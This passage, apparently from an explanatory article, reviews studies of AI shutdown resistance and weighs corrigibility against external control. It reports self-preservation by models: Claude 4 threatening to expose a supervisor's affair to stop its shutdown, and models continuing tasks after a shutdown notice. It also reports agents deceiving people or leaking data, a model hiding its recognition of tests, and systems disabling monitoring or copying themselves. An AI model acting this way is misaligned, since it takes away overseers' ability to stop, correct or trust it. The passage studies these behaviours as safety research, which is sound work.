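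The scheme doesn't have to work perfectly to be useful, because developers could add it to other safety measures. But if people rely on the system for a service, the scheme causes an outage when the system's abilities increase.

### Tests on language models

The theories describe agents with definite goals. Language models don't fit that description neatly, so researchers have also tested how they respond to shutdown. In one experiment Thorstad discusses, Anthropic's Claude 4 could infer from fictional emails that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair. It threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor canceled the shutdown.

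Thorstad considers a study by Jeremy Schlatter, Benjamin Weinstein-Raun and Jeffrey Ladish the most comprehensive so far. They released it in 2025 and published a revised version in 2026. They gave 13 models a series of math problems, which each model had to request one at a time. Partway through, a notice warned that the next request would trigger a script to shut the model down. If the model still managed to answer later problems, the researchers counted this as resistance.

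OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs when they had no instruction about whether to allow it. An instruction to comply cut the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. When the researchers made clear that the shutdown should go ahead even if it interrupted the task, Grok 4 still resisted in 67% of runs. Telling it that the shutdown took priority over every other instruction lowered the rate to 2%.

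The high rates without an instruction are weak evidence of a drive to survive. The models had a task to finish and no reason to think that anyone wanted them to leave it unfinished. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind ran follow-up tests on three leading models. According to Thorstad, the resistance disappeared when they explained exactly how to allow the shutdown, and also when they said the reason for it was that the model would be wiped and replaced by a more capable system. A model trying to preserve itself should have resisted more after being told that.

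Thorstad adds that the study used a single task, that nothing harmful depended on the outcome, and that most of the 13 models gave little cause for concern. These points count against drawing conclusions about catastrophes from the study, but they are less reassuring for an operator who needs a command to work every time. If each of the bookkeeping service's 20 agent program nodes independently ignored a command 2% of the time, the chance that at least one kept going would be 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%.

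*The Shadow Self*, a broader benchmark by Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), tested agents based on 21 models in realistic scenarios, such as an overcrowded hospital, that contained no harmful instructions. Each scenario centered on a possible motive for misbehavior. When the motive was to resist shutdown or restrictions, the agents took a harmful action, such as deceiving someone or leaking private data, in 15.8% of cases on average. Because this figure counts harmful actions rather than blocked shutdowns, it isn't directly comparable with Grok 4's 72%.

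Comparing motives within the benchmark is more informative. The average across all motives was 20.9%, and the highest rate, 26.0%, was for saving effort by taking shortcuts. Chen and colleagues suggest that safety training has concentrated on shutdown. The rate of blackmail was only 0.3%, which suggests that the case of Claude 4 and the supervisor depended heavily on its particular setup. A general instruction to behave ethically didn't help much. It lowered the rate of harmful actions by OpenAI's GPT-4.1 from 20% to 17%, preventing some but causing others.

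Newer tests are designed to fix some of these problems. *Instrumental Choices* (2026) gives agents ordinary command-line tasks in which a shortcut could help them keep running or gain resources. The test varies whether the rules permit the shortcut and how useful the shortcut is, which helps distinguish confusion about instructions from a tendency to stay on. *ShutdownMod* (October 2026) is meant to turn any record of an agent's work into a shutdown test, so that researchers need not rely on one artificial task. The published rates for o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 may be a poor guide to their successors, because these models date from 2025.

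Better models can also make the tests harder to interpret. Lee and colleagues cite audits of Anthropic's Claude Mythos, which found signs that the model recognized shutdown scenarios as tests without mentioning this in its written reasoning. If a model complies because it has recognized a test, its compliance is weak evidence of how it would behave in a real emergency.

### Whether external control is enough

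Whether an agent would agree to be shut down is largely unimportant if it runs on known machines, has narrow credentials and can't access the control path, because the operator can cut the power. The cloud provider can delete the bookkeeping agent's servers whatever the model outputs. External control also covers cases that corrigibility can't, such as a thief who has retrained the model or a bug that keeps the agent from processing the shutdown order.

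External control is weaker against a system that can affect the controls. In Carey's example, even a hard-coded shutdown failed once the system could avoid the point where it took effect. Perez finds that engineers have made real progress on the problem of resistance but still have no robust solution. Someone also has to decide to use the controls, and Conitzer observes that people may misjudge whether a system needs stopping or may not want to give up its benefits.

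A system that resists shutdown may also make external control more likely to fail, by disabling monitoring or starting copies elsewhere. Suppose that the system resists in 5% of emergencies and that external control fails in 5%. If these failures were independent, both would happen in 0.25% of emergencies. If external control fails half the time against a system that resists, both happen in 2.5%, ten times as often. Keeping the controls out of the system's reach brings the figure back toward 0.25%.

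Corrigibility can't replace external control, because nobody can yet confirm that a model has it. A company can test a power cutoff every month and measure the result, but a model that behaves well in a test may not do so in an emergency. Corrigibility also does nothing if the shutdown order never arrives, unless the system has a rule for what to do when it loses contact.

A corrigible system can help in ways that external controls can't. It can report that its control path has failed, list the tasks it has started elsewhere and finish a transaction safely before it stops. It also leaves the controls intact for the next emergency. The bookkeeping company should therefore train its agent to cooperate and test whether it does, but set up credentials, leases and power controls to work even if the agent doesn't cooperate.
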